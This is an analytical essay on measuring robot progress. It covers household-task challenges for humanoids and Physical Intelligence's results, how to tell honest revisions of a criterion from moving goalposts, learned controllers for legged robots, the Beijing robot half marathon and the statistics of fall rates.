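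The requirements conflict because tests with clear answers tend to be artificial, while tests based on real work change as AI improves. If a milestone is the share of open requests on software projects that an AI can handle, developers will use AI to clear the ones it can handle, and the rest will always look too hard. Newman calls such milestones self-polluting. In his earlier version, he considered using a fixed set of requests, but saw that testers would then need a substitute for the projects' own reviewers and that solutions might leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified used a fixed set and ran into both problems.

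He thought only two of his own milestones met all four requirements: doing laundry in random houses and getting a top score in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for students. The second is doubtful by his own reasoning, because the Putnam, like the bar exam, consists of short, self-contained questions, and people who do well at it usually have other abilities that a machine may lack.

Newman's requirements help in choosing a test, but they don't cover how far a technology has to get from the laboratory. Rodney Brooks's predictions do, by giving separate dates for a laboratory demonstration, an expensive product and an affordable one. In 2018, for example, he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home would reach these stages no earlier than 2026, 2030 and 2035 respectively. Each stage adds requirements. A demonstration needs one success in a place the team knows. A product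 has to work for strangers without the team present, and an affordable one has to do so within a budget.

The gaps between these stages can be long. Brooks wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from laboratory demonstration to deployed robot in under ten years. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson makes the same point about Waymo, which was driving on roads in 2009 but couldn't sell him a ride until 2024. Rivière and Denain use a finer scale with five levels: early research, significant limits in the laboratory, validated in the laboratory, pilot deployment and production deployment. In February 2026 they placed key use at the second level, folding basic laundry at the third and warehouse picking at the fifth.

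Stages are less useful when a product exists but the claim covers more than the product does. DYNA's robots folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed as good enough. This is strong evidence that the robots can fold towels for businesses, but weak evidence that they can fold a family's laundry, which comes in dozens of shapes.

### Holson's challenges and the robot that met them

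*Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (Holson, September 2025) set 15 household tasks, one for each bronze, silver and gold medal in five events. The tasks included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and washing a greasy pan. The robot had to be general-purpose and work autonomously. Each entry was a video at normal speed without cuts. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken, and the first robot to succeed won.

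Holson chose tasks that he thought would need new techniques. Developers at the time mostly trained robots on hundreds of examples recorded while a person steered the machine. These robots had little or no sense of touch or force, so he picked tasks that seemed to depend on touch, force or fine finger control. He expected the hardest to take a year or a year and a half.

Physical Intelligence announced its results about three and a half months later in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). It had completed 10 of the 15 tasks within the rules, including the gold-medal tasks in three events. Scientific American reports 11, probably because it includes the orange, but Holson's own records support 10. Two other teams had won bronze medals, for a round-knob door and for rolling socks, and Holson listed three of the original tasks as unclaimed.

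The company reports an average success rate of 52%. Average task progress, which gives credit for partly finished jobs, was 72%. Understanding AI found that the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. The table compares Holson's rules and the company's result with the eight parts of a criterion.

| Part | Holson's rules | Physical Intelligence's result |
|---|---|---|
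| Operating domain | One place, which the entrant chooses | The company's own setups |
| Tasks | 15, many with start and end states | 10 completed |
| Disturbances | None required | None reported |
| Human help | None during the run | None during the run; people recorded demonstrations beforehand |
| Reliability | One success | 52% on average |
| Standard of comparison | Holson's own time | 4 to 10 times human time on almost all tasks |
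| Resources | Up to 10 times his time; no limit on training | Under 9 hours of data for most tasks |
| Who runs the test | The entrant films it and Holson judges | The company |

The result meets Holson's challenge but falls well short of household competence, most obviously in reliability. If each job succeeds 52% of the time, independently of the others, the robot has a 27% chance of completing two in a row and a 14% chance of completing three. A single video can't reveal this, because a robot with a 52% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Physical Intelligence deserves credit for publishing its success rate, which the rules did not require.

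The other gap is in the domain, since Rivière and Denain found no demonstration that the robot could use a key on other locks or doors. It lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. Holson said that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. The robot's slow speed matters less, since most of these jobs aren't urgent.

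The same result is much stronger evidence for a different claim, that one general robot model can learn a new hand task from a modest amount of data. For that claim, each task counts as one trial. An outsider chose the tasks, and the company completed 10 of them, most with under nine hours of data each. The sock task took about eight hours of data, or 176 successful examples. The team also trained a comparison model that had learned from text and images but had no earlier training on robots. It completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress, so the earlier robot training accounts for most of the difference in results. The claim still needs a required success rate, because "learned" here can mean succeeding half the time.

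Newer systems may need less data. Generalist announced in August 2026 that its latest model could do a new task after one human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks of up to ten minutes. These are the companies' own accounts. Testing them would require setting the tasks, the success rate and the number of trials before the companies saw any of these.

### Moving the goalposts

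After the results came in, Holson published a harder set of tasks, including catching an egg, hammering a nail and fitting a duvet cover. People often complain that sceptics set harder tests whenever a machine succeeds. Newman describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, and someone else writes a program that passes it. Because people understand how the program works, they decide that the test never required intelligence, and they propose another. This happened with chess and with the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation.

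The complaint confuses changing a criterion because a machine has met it with discovering that the criterion was a poor proxy for the ability people cared about. The two look alike from outside because in both cases somebody says "that doesn't count" after a success.

Several things help to tell an honest revision of a criterion from moving the goalposts. A critic who has found that a test is a poor proxy can name an ability that it was supposed to indicate and show that the system lacks it. The bar exam, which GPT-4 passed, is an example of such a test. Understanding how a system works does not show that it lacks an ability, since by that standard a future theory of the brain would disqualify people too. The critic should also accept that the machine passed the old test and that anyone who predicted it would not was wrong. The new criterion should apply equally to systems that the critic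 likes and, where the comparison is with people, to people.

Holson's revisions are mostly honest. He recorded the early wins, said they had come over a year sooner than he expected, and cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. The ketchup task is a better proxy for cleaning than the earlier tasks, which a robot could pass by wiping without cleaning. The duvet cover task is just harder, and success at it would support a different claim.

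The task with the keys is less clear. Holson's original rules had someone drop the keys into the robot's hand, but Physical Intelligence's robot picked them up from a table. In his second set he kept a stricter version open, in which the robot has to take the dropped keys and unlock the door without using its other hand. The ban on using the other hand was new, although he had originally written that the task called for "very challenging in-hand manipulation". He was partly enforcing the old criterion and partly adding to it, and readers can tell the two apart only because he had published the first version.

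Supporters can also change the criteria after the fact, usually by narrowing the claim. In 2016 Lyft's president predicted that fully autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. That prediction was specific enough to check, and it was wrong. Supporters could have defended a looser forecast, that cars would "drive themselves" by 2021, by limiting it to a few districts of one city.

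Writing down the eight parts beforehand lets readers see whether anyone later loosens or tightens the criteria. It also helps to write down what a pass would show and what finding would prove the test a poor proxy. For the laundry milestone, a pass in 29 random homes might show that the robot can do the washing in at least 90% of the homes in that area. The test might prove a poor proxy if robots that passed turned out to need a technician's visit every week. A sceptic could then reject the milestone without changing the criteria, because its supporters would have agreed in advance that weekly repairs would count against it.

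## What made legged robots able to walk on rough ground

In 2009 the robots in a US military research programme crossed terrain that people had scanned in advance. By January 2022 a four-legged robot had hiked a mountain trail in Switzerland in about the time a hiking guide allows for people. The gain is large, and the researchers published enough detail to examine how much of it came from new ideas, faster simulation or better machines.

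### Controllers written by hand

A robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into commands for the motors, many times a second. In the 1980s the roboticist Marc Raibert built machines that hopped on one leg or ran on two or four. His controllers used simple rules, such as putting the foot further forward to slow down and further back to speed up. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) credits these machines with showing that simple feedback could produce robust movement.

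On rough ground a robot also has to choose where to step. In 2005 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called Learning Locomotion. It gave every team the same robot, Boston Dynamics' LittleDog, so that they could concentrate on software. Four of the six teams completed the challenge by the end of the programme in 2009. Ha and colleagues note that learning made up only a small part of the software, despite the programme's name. The teams mostly relied on planning. They typically scored each spot on a scanned map with a handmade formula and computed a path in advance, which doesn't work on unmapped ground.

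At the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge finals, held on a mock disaster site, several humanoid robots fell while opening doors, getting out of a vehicle or crossing rubble. The ground did not cause every fall, but the falls showed how easily some of the world's most advanced robots toppled.

*Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) explains why handwritten controllers failed outdoors. Engineers wrote separate routines for stepping, slipping and so on, with rules for switching between them. The rules depended on whether a foot was touching the ground or sliding, which was usually detected using thresholds that engineers had tuned by experiment. In mud, snow or thick vegetation, this detection became erratic. If a branch catches a leg halfway up the shin, for example, a rule triggered by contact at the foot never takes effect. Engineers could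 add a rule for each new case, but the controllers became laborious to maintain and still failed in cases nobody had foreseen.

### Training with a teacher and a student

Lee and colleagues replaced most of these rules with a neural network. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, weighs about 44 kg. It walked blind, using only sensors in its joints and a unit that measures its body's movement.

The network learned by reinforcement learning in a physics simulator. It tries actions, gets a reward r at each time step t for moving in the commanded direction, and changes so as to increase the expected total

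Σ γᵗ rₜ.

The discount γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. In the team's next system, γ was 0.996 and the network acted 50 times a second, so a reward five seconds away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Learning this way takes millions of steps, many of which end in a fall, so it is much easier in simulation than on a real robot. The difficulty is getting the trained controller to work on the physical machine, which is called sim-to-real transfer, because the network may depend on errors in the simulator. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated stairs whose risers were not quite vertical. The network learned to exploit the slant and then did badly on real stairs, so the team rebuilt the simulated ones out of boxes.

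By 2020, researchers already had two ways to help a controller trained in simulation work on a real robot. They could model the motors accurately, using a network trained to imitate how the real ones respond, or they could vary the simulated physics at random. Miki and colleagues changed the masses of the simulated robot's body and legs from one attempt to the next, pushed it, and sometimes made its feet slippery. A controller that works only for one exact mass will fail in most of these simulations, so training tends to produce one that copes with the whole range. If the real robot falls within that range, the controller should work on it too.

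Lee and colleagues used both remedies but found that they were not enough for rough ground. A blind network trained directly did not learn to walk in a reasonable time, so they split the training into two stages.

In the first stage they trained a teacher, a network that exists only in the simulation and receives information that the real robot cannot measure, including the height of the ground at nine points around each foot, the friction, the forces on the feet and any push from outside. With this information the teacher learns quickly. The simulator also favours hills, steps and stairs that the teacher can cross between 50% and 90% of the time. The teacher learns little from terrain that is too hard, because each attempt ends early, or from terrain that it can already cross reliably.

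In the second stage they trained a student, which receives only what the real robot's own sensors can supply, but remembers the last two seconds of it. The student learns by imitation. For each situation, training reduces the error

(ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²,

where ā is the teacher's action and a is the student's. The teacher also compresses its information about the ground into a short list of numbers, l̄, and l is the student's estimate of that list. To make l match l̄, the student has to infer the ground from what its legs have just felt. The student controls the simulated robot during this stage, and the teacher supplies the right answer for wherever it ends up. Otherwise the student would never learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

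The researchers then copied the student unchanged to the real robot. When a front foot hit a step 16.8 cm high, the robot lifted the foot over it on the next stride. It raised its left front foot by up to 22.5 cm, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground. Nobody had programmed this reflex. It also worked when the shin hit an obstacle, where a rule based on foot contact fails.

### What the blind robot could do

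The simulation contained only rigid ground, yet the real robot walked through mud, snow and plants. In a forest, the team compared the learned controller with an earlier one that planned the same robot's movements by mathematical optimisation. The learned controller averaged 0.45 metres a second on moss and 0.34 in mud, while the older one averaged 0.20 on both. In thick vegetation the learned controller averaged 0.25, and the older one has no recorded speed. These figures understate the difference because they leave out the older controller's falls, after which a person had to set the robot upright.

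Indoors, the researchers drove the robot at single steps of various heights, ten times per condition. With a 10 kg load, which it had never carried in simulation, the robot could still climb steps of up to 13.4 cm using the learned controller, but could not climb any using the older one. Two robots also completed four one-hour missions in DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, an underground search contest, without a controller failure.

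Ten successes in ten trials show only that reliability is at least 74%, at 95% confidence, and four perfect missions show only that it is at least 47%. The trials are better evidence that the new controller beats the old one, because the old one failed so often under the same conditions.

Lee and colleagues reported that their robot had only one gait, a trot. It could detect obstacles only by bumping into them, so it walked cautiously, and it would walk off a cliff if told to.

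### Adding sight without depending on it

Cameras and laser scanners let a robot detect a step before hitting it, but they can easily produce a wrong map of the terrain. Tall grass looks like a solid obstacle, snow can leave a hole in the map, and a shiny floor can look like a trench. Many earlier controllers relied on the map being accurate, and the most robust ones didn't use a map outdoors.

Miki and colleagues trained a student that learns when to trust the map. It receives 52 height readings around each foot, and in training the team corrupted these in three ways. In 60% of training runs the errors were ordinary ones. In 30% the map was shifted far out of place, as happens when the robot slips or stands in deep snow, and in 10% it was so noisy that it was useless. The student combines the readings with its memory of what its legs have felt:

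belief = estimate from memory + α × map features.

The network sets each α between 0 and 1 at every step. When α is near 0, the robot ignores that part of the map and walks almost as if blind.

The researchers tested this with a foam block that looked solid, a transparent box that the sensors could hardly detect, and covered sensors. In each case the robot first acted on wrong or incomplete data from these sensors, then corrected its estimate of the ground after touching it.

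They also compared the new controller with the blind one from 2020 on wooden steps, with ten trials at each height. The blind controller's success rate dropped at 20 cm, while the new one reliably climbed steps up to 30.5 cm high. The new controller also walked twice as fast on flat ground, at 1.2 metres a second, and turned five times as fast. A trial counted as a success only if the robot got over the step within five seconds. This limit favours the faster controller, but the blind robot's legs were also getting stuck.

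On Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, the robot completed a 2.2 km loop with 120 metres of climbing in 78 minutes, compared with 76 minutes in a hiking planner. It did not fall, and it stopped only for people to change its batteries and reattach a shoe. The hike counts as a single trial for estimating reliability, though the route was varied.

The 2022 robot still treated ground it could not see as continuous, so it might step off a narrow ledge or a stepping stone. It also could not free a leg from a narrow hole or climb a high ledge. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports progress on some of these problems. A four-legged robot, using a single controller that ran on its onboard computer, crossed stairs, hurdles, gaps and stepping stones, and reached 6 metres a second for an instant during a jump down.

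### Five controllers on one robot

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*. They ran five blind controllers on the same model of robot, the Unitree Go2, so differences in motors cannot explain the results. One was the manufacturer's own, also trained by reinforcement learning, and three were recent research methods called CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ. The fifth was the team's version of CTS, in which the student consists of several small networks and another network that weights their outputs according to the situation.

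The paper also introduces RoboGauge, a test meant to predict from simulation how well a controller will work on the real robot. The team trains a controller in one simulator and tests it in another, because a controller that relies on the quirks of the first should do worse in the second. RoboGauge covers seven kinds of terrain with nine levels of friction. For each combination, it finds the hardest version of the terrain that the robot can cross and scores how smoothly, safely and accurately the robot moves.

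| Controller | RoboGauge score | Stayed up after a sideways pull of 80–100 newtons | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle | Steps completed on tiled stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.67 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 85 of 85 |
| CTS | 0.58 | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18 of 85 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 24 of 85 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 12 of 85 |
| Unitree's built-in controller | – | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 85 of 85 |

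The obstacle result is convincing even with 20 trials, because no other controller succeeded once. The lead over CTS in the pull test is less certain, because a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. The 17 and 18 successes in 20 trials are only enough to claim success rates of at least about 66% and 72%. The stairs column counts steps rather than separate attempts, so 85 out of 85 is much weaker evidence than 85 successful trials. Wu and colleagues also report a 100% success rate outdoors, on sand, ice and slopes, but don't say how many trials they ran.

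RoboGauge ranked the four research controllers in the same order as the pull test. A random ranking of four controllers would match one time in 24, so the agreement is encouraging but far from proof. CTS and HIM switched places on the stairs.

The reason the new controller won is less clear. It scored 16% higher than CTS on RoboGauge, but the team attributes an 11% rise in the peak score to its changes to the training commands and rewards. If CTS was trained without those changes, the changes may account for most of the difference. Controllers that arranged the small networks in other ways scored only 3% to 5% lower. The team also trained the rival methods itself, and a shared configuration can suit one method better than another, as with optimizers for language models.

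### Ideas, simulators and motors

Ha and colleagues attribute the rapid progress to affordable and reliable hardware, better simulators and learning algorithms that scale. They don't say how much each contributed, but the experiments allow a rough estimate.

Lee and colleagues tested these ideas with ablations, training each version five times and running 100 simulated trials for each test. A student trained without the teacher could neither walk on a slope nor climb a step, and a teacher trained without the adjustable terrain did substantially worse. Cutting the student's memory from two seconds to a fiftieth of a second hardly mattered on smooth slopes but made the student much worse at steps. A sideways push moved the robot 35.5% less off course with the full memory than with the short one.

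Miki and colleagues ran a similar test on the part that decides how far to trust the map. With a fairly accurate map, removing this part increased the gap between the student's actions and the teacher's on all ten kinds of terrain, by about 19% on large steps. With a very noisy map, the versions with and without this part did about equally well, as expected if the robot was ignoring the map. We can't credit this part alone with the difference between 20 cm and 30.5 cm on real steps, because the 2022 controller differed from the blind one in several other ways.

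All of these ablations took place in simulation, so they show that the parts helped the network learn, but not how much each one helped the real robot on mud or snow.

Faster simulation on graphics processors (GPUs) came too late to explain the first result. Lee and colleagues published it in October 2020, and Isaac Gym, the GPU simulator that Wu and colleagues used, appeared in 2021. But GPU simulation did make the method much faster to use. For each round of updates to the teacher, Miki and colleagues collected 250 time steps from each of 1,000 simulated robots, or about 83 minutes of simulated walking in total. According to Ha and colleagues, a GPU simulator can produce nearly a million steps a second. At that rate, the 250,000 steps in a round would take about a quarter of a second. Wu and colleagues trained 8,192 simulated robots at once.

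More computing power may also replace part of the idea. Lee and colleagues needed a teacher because direct training took too long. CTS trains its teacher and student together, and HIM and DreamWaQ also learn in one stage. All three learned to walk with 8,192 simulated robots, so a separate teacher stage is not essential. But these methods also changed how the network learns, and CTS still depends on giving one network information that the other lacks. To separate the effect of computing power from the effect of these changes, someone would have to train Lee's blind network directly, with thousands of times as much simulation, and see whether it ever matched the version trained with a teacher.

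Better motors are the hardest cause to assess. An electric motor usually needs gears to produce enough force for a leg. High gear ratios create so much friction that the leg can't yield when it hits something, and the controller can't set the leg's force just by setting the motor's current. Engineers used to add springs or force sensors, but both have drawbacks. From the mid-2010s, stronger motors with low gear ratios solved the problem more simply, and Ha and colleagues write that these motors revolutionised the field. Cheap robots with this design, such as Unitree's, let many more laboratories run experiments.

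ANYmal, however, belongs to the older type with springs, so the new motors can't explain the results of 2020 and 2022. Lee and colleagues' controller also outperformed the older one on the same robot, and their method worked on two generations of ANYmal with different motors. In Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds*, Nathan Lambert suggests that the Zurich laboratory, which also helps develop ANYmal, may have improved the robot in ways that made learning easier, though he says only insiders could confirm this. Nobody has run the new controllers on a robot from 2009, so good hardware may well have been necessary. But it wasn't sufficient, because ANYmal kept falling with the older controller.

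### A new idea or a good assembly of old ones?

The case against calling this a conceptual advance is that its ingredients already existed. Lee and colleagues used a learning algorithm from 2015 that they describe as "off-the-shelf", and Miki and colleagues used one from 2017. Training robots with randomly varied physics dates from 2017 or 2018, and the teacher-student method comes from *Learning by Cheating*, a 2019 paper on self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues' main change to that method was to train the teacher by reinforcement learning instead of expert demonstrations. Karpathy's description of AlexNet as the "final assembly" of existing parts would also fit this work.

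Handwritten controllers were also still improving. Lee and colleagues judged their robot to be more stable on loose debris than ANYmal was with earlier controllers, but about as stable as the best robots elsewhere. In 2021 Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas ran a parkour course, adjusting its planned movements as it went. Ha and colleagues say both learning and optimisation have been very successful on four-legged robots.

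The argument for counting this as conceptual progress is that the robot handles unknown ground by a different mechanism. Older controllers explicitly estimated contact and slipping, using thresholds chosen by engineers. The student network infers what it needs from recent measurements of the robot's own body, after being trained to imitate a network that had better information. This approach came from work on cars, so it passes the test of mechanism only if an idea can count as new when it solves a problem in a new field.

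The training method clearly passes the transfer test. Other laboratories soon used related methods on other four-legged robots, and in 2021 Siekmann and colleagues trained a two-legged robot in simulation to climb stairs blind. Ha and colleagues report a rapid rise in similar methods for humanoids. Two legs are much less stable than four, though, so success on ANYmal is weak evidence of how reliable a humanoid will be.

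The evidence for reach is good but limited to specific comparisons. The learned controller crossed vegetation that stopped the older one, and training with the teacher succeeded where direct training had failed in the time available. Neither comparison rules out that a handwritten controller could have done the same with more work.

Learning has only partly replaced hand design. People wrote quite a lot of Miki's system, although *Recent Approaches for Perceptive Legged Locomotion* (2022) describes it as a "learn everything" approach. The network adjusted a ready-made stepping motion, a conventional program built the map, and the researchers tuned the rewards by watching how the simulated robot moved. Later in 2022, another team also removed the map and the planning of footholds, which Lambert presents as an instance of Sutton's bitter lesson.

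The method also led to predictions that could have failed. Lee and colleagues showed that a robot trained in a simulator without mud or snow could walk in both, which many people could reasonably have doubted in 2020. They also wrote that the same approach should yield a robot that uses vision when it is available and keeps walking when vision fails. Miki and colleagues had such a robot 15 months later. This second prediction was partly a research plan, and much the same team carried it out, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

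Teacher-and-student training for legged robots is therefore best classed as a minor conceptual advance, comparable to a network design such as the LSTM rather than to backpropagation. It made the largest measured difference in the 2020 experiments, but cheap motors and GPU simulation did more to spread it.

How well the method extends beyond walking depends on the simulator. Lambert suggests that it worked on four-legged robots first because they are stable enough to experiment on safely and their physics is fairly easy to model. Lee's robot could respond to mud as if it were an unusual kind of hard ground and still cross it. But a robot folding a shirt must account for how the cloth bends, and Ha and colleagues note that the rigid contacts in most simulators are a limitation for tasks where softness is essential.

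## Whether robots have reached robust locomotion

"Robust locomotion" means walking reliably on real ground. To decide whether robots have reached it, people need to agree on which ground counts, how much help is allowed and how many falls are acceptable. Learned controllers have beaten older ones on the same four-legged robots, but that doesn't show that either kind is reliable enough to use.

The criterion below covers places where people walk every day, such as homes, workplaces, streets and parks. Its numbers are proposals. Someone buying a robot for one warehouse could leave stairs and mud out of the criterion.

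| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Surfaces | Wet and dry floors, loose rugs, paving, grass, gravel, mud and slopes of up to 20%, at sites that an outside tester picks at random |
| Stairs | Ordinary flights, up and down, with steps up to 20 cm high; fewer than one fall per 1,000 flights |
| Clutter | Cables, shoes and toys on the floor, 70 cm gaps between furniture, people and pets walking past |
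| Pushes | An unexpected shove from any side that changes the robot's speed by 0.5 metres a second |
| Payload | Up to a fifth of the robot's own weight |
| Duration | An eight-hour shift with at least four hours of walking |
| Recovery | The robot gets up by itself after at least nine falls in ten, and carries on |
| Human help | People choose the destination and change batteries; any other help counts as a fall |
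| Fall rate | Fewer than one fall per 100 km overall, and fewer than one per 10,000 km walked near people, both at 95% confidence |

Stairs have their own limit because a limit per kilometre can hide frequent falls on them. A robot that climbs one flight every 2 km could fall on nearly one flight in fifty and still average less than one fall per 100 km. The overall limit is generous, since a robot that walks 5 km a day could fall about every three weeks and still pass. That may be acceptable in an empty warehouse, but not for a heavy machine in a room with children, so the limit near people is a hundred times stricter.

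### The Beijing half marathon

The best-known evidence comes from races. Beijing E-Town, a development zone on the edge of the city, has held a half marathon for humanoid robots twice. In April 2025 the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. On 19 April 2026 Lightning, a robot built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The winner's average speed rose from 2.2 to 7.0 metres a second. Jacob Kiplimo had set the human record of 57 minutes and 20 seconds in Lisbon a month earlier.

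Finishing rates are better evidence of robustness than the winner's time. In 2025, only 6 of 21 robots finished (Smithsonian magazine, *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record*, 2026). In 2026, 47 teams finished, or just over 45% (Chenxi, *Humanoid robots breaks human marathon record! How much progress has been made?*, 2026). More than half of the teams failed to finish, even though the cutoff of three hours and 40 minutes allowed for a human jogging pace or slower.

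Most reported figures for the size of the 2026 field are consistent with each other. Over 100 teams with more than 300 robots had registered by March, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026). More than 70 teams attended a rehearsal the week before the race, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). Newsgd's *China's humanoid robot half marathon showcases nationwide industry momentum* gives "over 70 teams" and more than 300 robots for the race itself, probably by combining the number of teams at the rehearsal with the number of registered robots.

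Beijing Municipal Government's *2027 Beijing E-Town Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Opens Global Registration* (2026) gives the official post-race total as more than 100 competing teams. Chenxi's figures are consistent with this, since 47 finishers made up more than 45% of the field, which means at most 104 teams competed. If 70 teams had run, the completion rate would have been 67%. The number was therefore most likely between 101 and 104. For 2025, the official total is 20 teams rather than 21, which hardly changes the completion rate.

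#### Remote control and the 1.2 rule

Teams could steer their robots remotely or let them navigate on their own, and both kinds competed in one ranking. Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains that the organisers multiplied every remote-controlled time by 1.2. A remote-controlled Honor robot finished in 48:19, faster than Lightning's winning run, but its adjusted time was 57:59. It would have had to finish in about 42 minutes to win.

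Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics told Belt and Road Portal that the rule was meant to encourage work on autonomous navigation, so the factor of 1.2 is an incentive rather than an estimate of how much remote control helps. It seems to have worked, because about 40% of the teams chose autonomy, whereas most robots in 2025 had needed a person to steer them. 李 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, writes that the rules let people intervene in four kinds of situation, even for autonomous teams.

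Remote control weakens a claim about locomotion less than it would weaken a claim about housework. An operator normally sets the robot's speed and direction, while the robot's own controller moves the legs and keeps it upright. A remote-controlled run is therefore still evidence about the robot's balance, but not about its ability to choose a safe route.

#### Falls and the course

Reports conflict about whether the winner fell. Smithsonian magazine, citing the New York Times, writes that Lightning crashed into a barricade near the end, fell over and got up with people's help. Ara (2026) reports that the remote-controlled robot fell, 100 metres from the finish. Zhou (2026), in *Letter from China*, describes an Honor robot that couldn't stop in time and hit the safety barrier, but doesn't say which one it was. Honor entered several robots of the same model, so reporters may have confused them,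 or more than one may have fallen. Another team's robot fell at the start.

Sources also disagree about the course. Chenxi calls it flat, but Zhou reports slopes of up to 8%, 22 turns and 100 metres of climbing. 李 adds manhole covers and changes between hard and soft surfaces. The more detailed accounts are probably right, but the course was still mostly paved road, with no stairs. The four-legged robot ANYmal climbed 120 metres on a mountain hike about a tenth as long. The robots in the race also ran in a separate lane from the human runners, so they didn't have to weave through a crowd.

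A separate contest, the Baturu challenge, comes closer to testing robust locomotion. The organisers planned it for the day before the half-marathon, with 17 obstacles that combined simulated disasters and practical tasks. The number of falls there would be a better measure of robustness than the half-marathon time.

#### Where the speed came from

Honor engineer Du Xiaodi told the Associated Press that his team had modelled Lightning on outstanding human athletes. The robot is 169 cm tall, and its legs take up more than half of that, at about 95 cm. Long legs allow a longer stride. Lightning also has a powerful liquid-cooling system, which Honor developed largely in-house and which lets the motors work hard for longer before they overheat. According to Chenxi, Honor left off the hands and made the arms very thin.

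Better batteries probably saved time too. Chenxi writes that robots had commonly run 4 to 5 km per battery, and that a change took three or four minutes. At that rate, a half marathon needs four or five changes, which take 12 to 20 minutes. Lightning changed its battery once, and a change now takes about ten seconds. If the 2025 winner was typical, batteries account for roughly 11% to 18% of the 110-minute drop in the winning time.

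Tiangong Ultra's 2026 result gives a rough idea of how much of the gain came from Honor's design. It finished in 1 hour and 15 minutes, 2.1 times as fast as the year before, and Lightning was another 1.5 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of the gain appeared within the Tiangong line, so Lightning's legs can't explain most of it. Zhao Wen, who works on Tiangong's control software, credited better running control, communication and perception. Nobody outside the team can separate the effects of these improvements from those of hardware changes without a run that combines the new software with the 2025 machine.

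Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, thinks the result reflects China's skill at manufacturing robot hardware more than any significant scientific advance. The known causes fit his view, since longer legs, cooler motors and faster battery changes are useful engineering but not new ideas about how to make a robot walk.

### How far a robot must go without falling

Even if Lightning had run the whole race without falling, one run would be weak evidence of reliability. The rule of three for separate trials has a counterpart for distance. Suppose that a robot falls at random, at an average rate of λ falls per kilometre. The chance that it covers d kilometres without a fall is

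e^(−λd).

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λd = ln 20, or about 3. A fall-free distance d therefore rules out only fall rates above 3/d at 95% confidence. For a half marathon of 21.1 km, the limit is 3 ÷ 21.1 = 0.14 falls per kilometre, or one every 7 km.

| Distance without a fall | Fall rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 100 m | One every 33 m |
| 2.2 km | One every 0.7 km |
| 21.1 km | One every 7 km |
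| 300 km | One every 100 km |
| 30,000 km | One every 10,000 km |

If Lightning did fall once, the limit becomes one fall every 4.4 km. Showing that a robot falls less than once per 100 km takes about 300 km without a fall, or just over 14 half marathons. If the robot falls once, the distance rises to about 474 km. Both distances are feasible, since a robot moving at a brisk 1.5 metres a second covers 300 km in 56 hours.

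The stricter limit for walking near people is harder to check with one robot, but a fleet could do it. A hundred robots each walking 10 km a day would cover 30,000 km in a month.

The half marathon could have provided far more evidence than the winner's run. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalty times. If the judges also noted every fall, the organisers could publish a fall rate for all the entrants. The 47 finishers alone covered about 990 km. That rate would have to include the robots that dropped out, because many of those most likely to fall were among them.

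The formula assumes that robots fall at a constant rate, which may not be true of real robots. Worn parts make falls more frequent, and most falls may happen at a few difficult places. A tester should therefore spread the test distance over many sites and include robots that have already worked for months.

### Faster than a human sprinter

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds three times. The event had 2,056 robots from 666 teams, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). One robot ran 9.39 seconds on the first day, and a robot ran 8.86 seconds three days later. Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s* (2026) reports that Tiangong Ultra then won the final in 8.64 seconds.

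The same article gives the best time at the 2025 games as "over 12 seconds", but an earlier report, Global Times' *Humanoid robot breaks human 100m record with 9.39 dash* (2026), gives 21.50 seconds. The slower figure is probably right, because Understanding AI also reports more than 20 seconds. Sprinting speed therefore more than doubled in a year.

The robot that ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds hit a padded barrier at the finish and fell. In ETV Bharat's *A Chinese Humanoid Robot Sets A New 100-Metre Sprint Record* (2026), Dennis Hong, a mechanical engineering professor at UCLA, called the run a significant milestone. He said balance, impacts and motor strength become harder to manage as speed increases. But he thought the fall raised more meaningful questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

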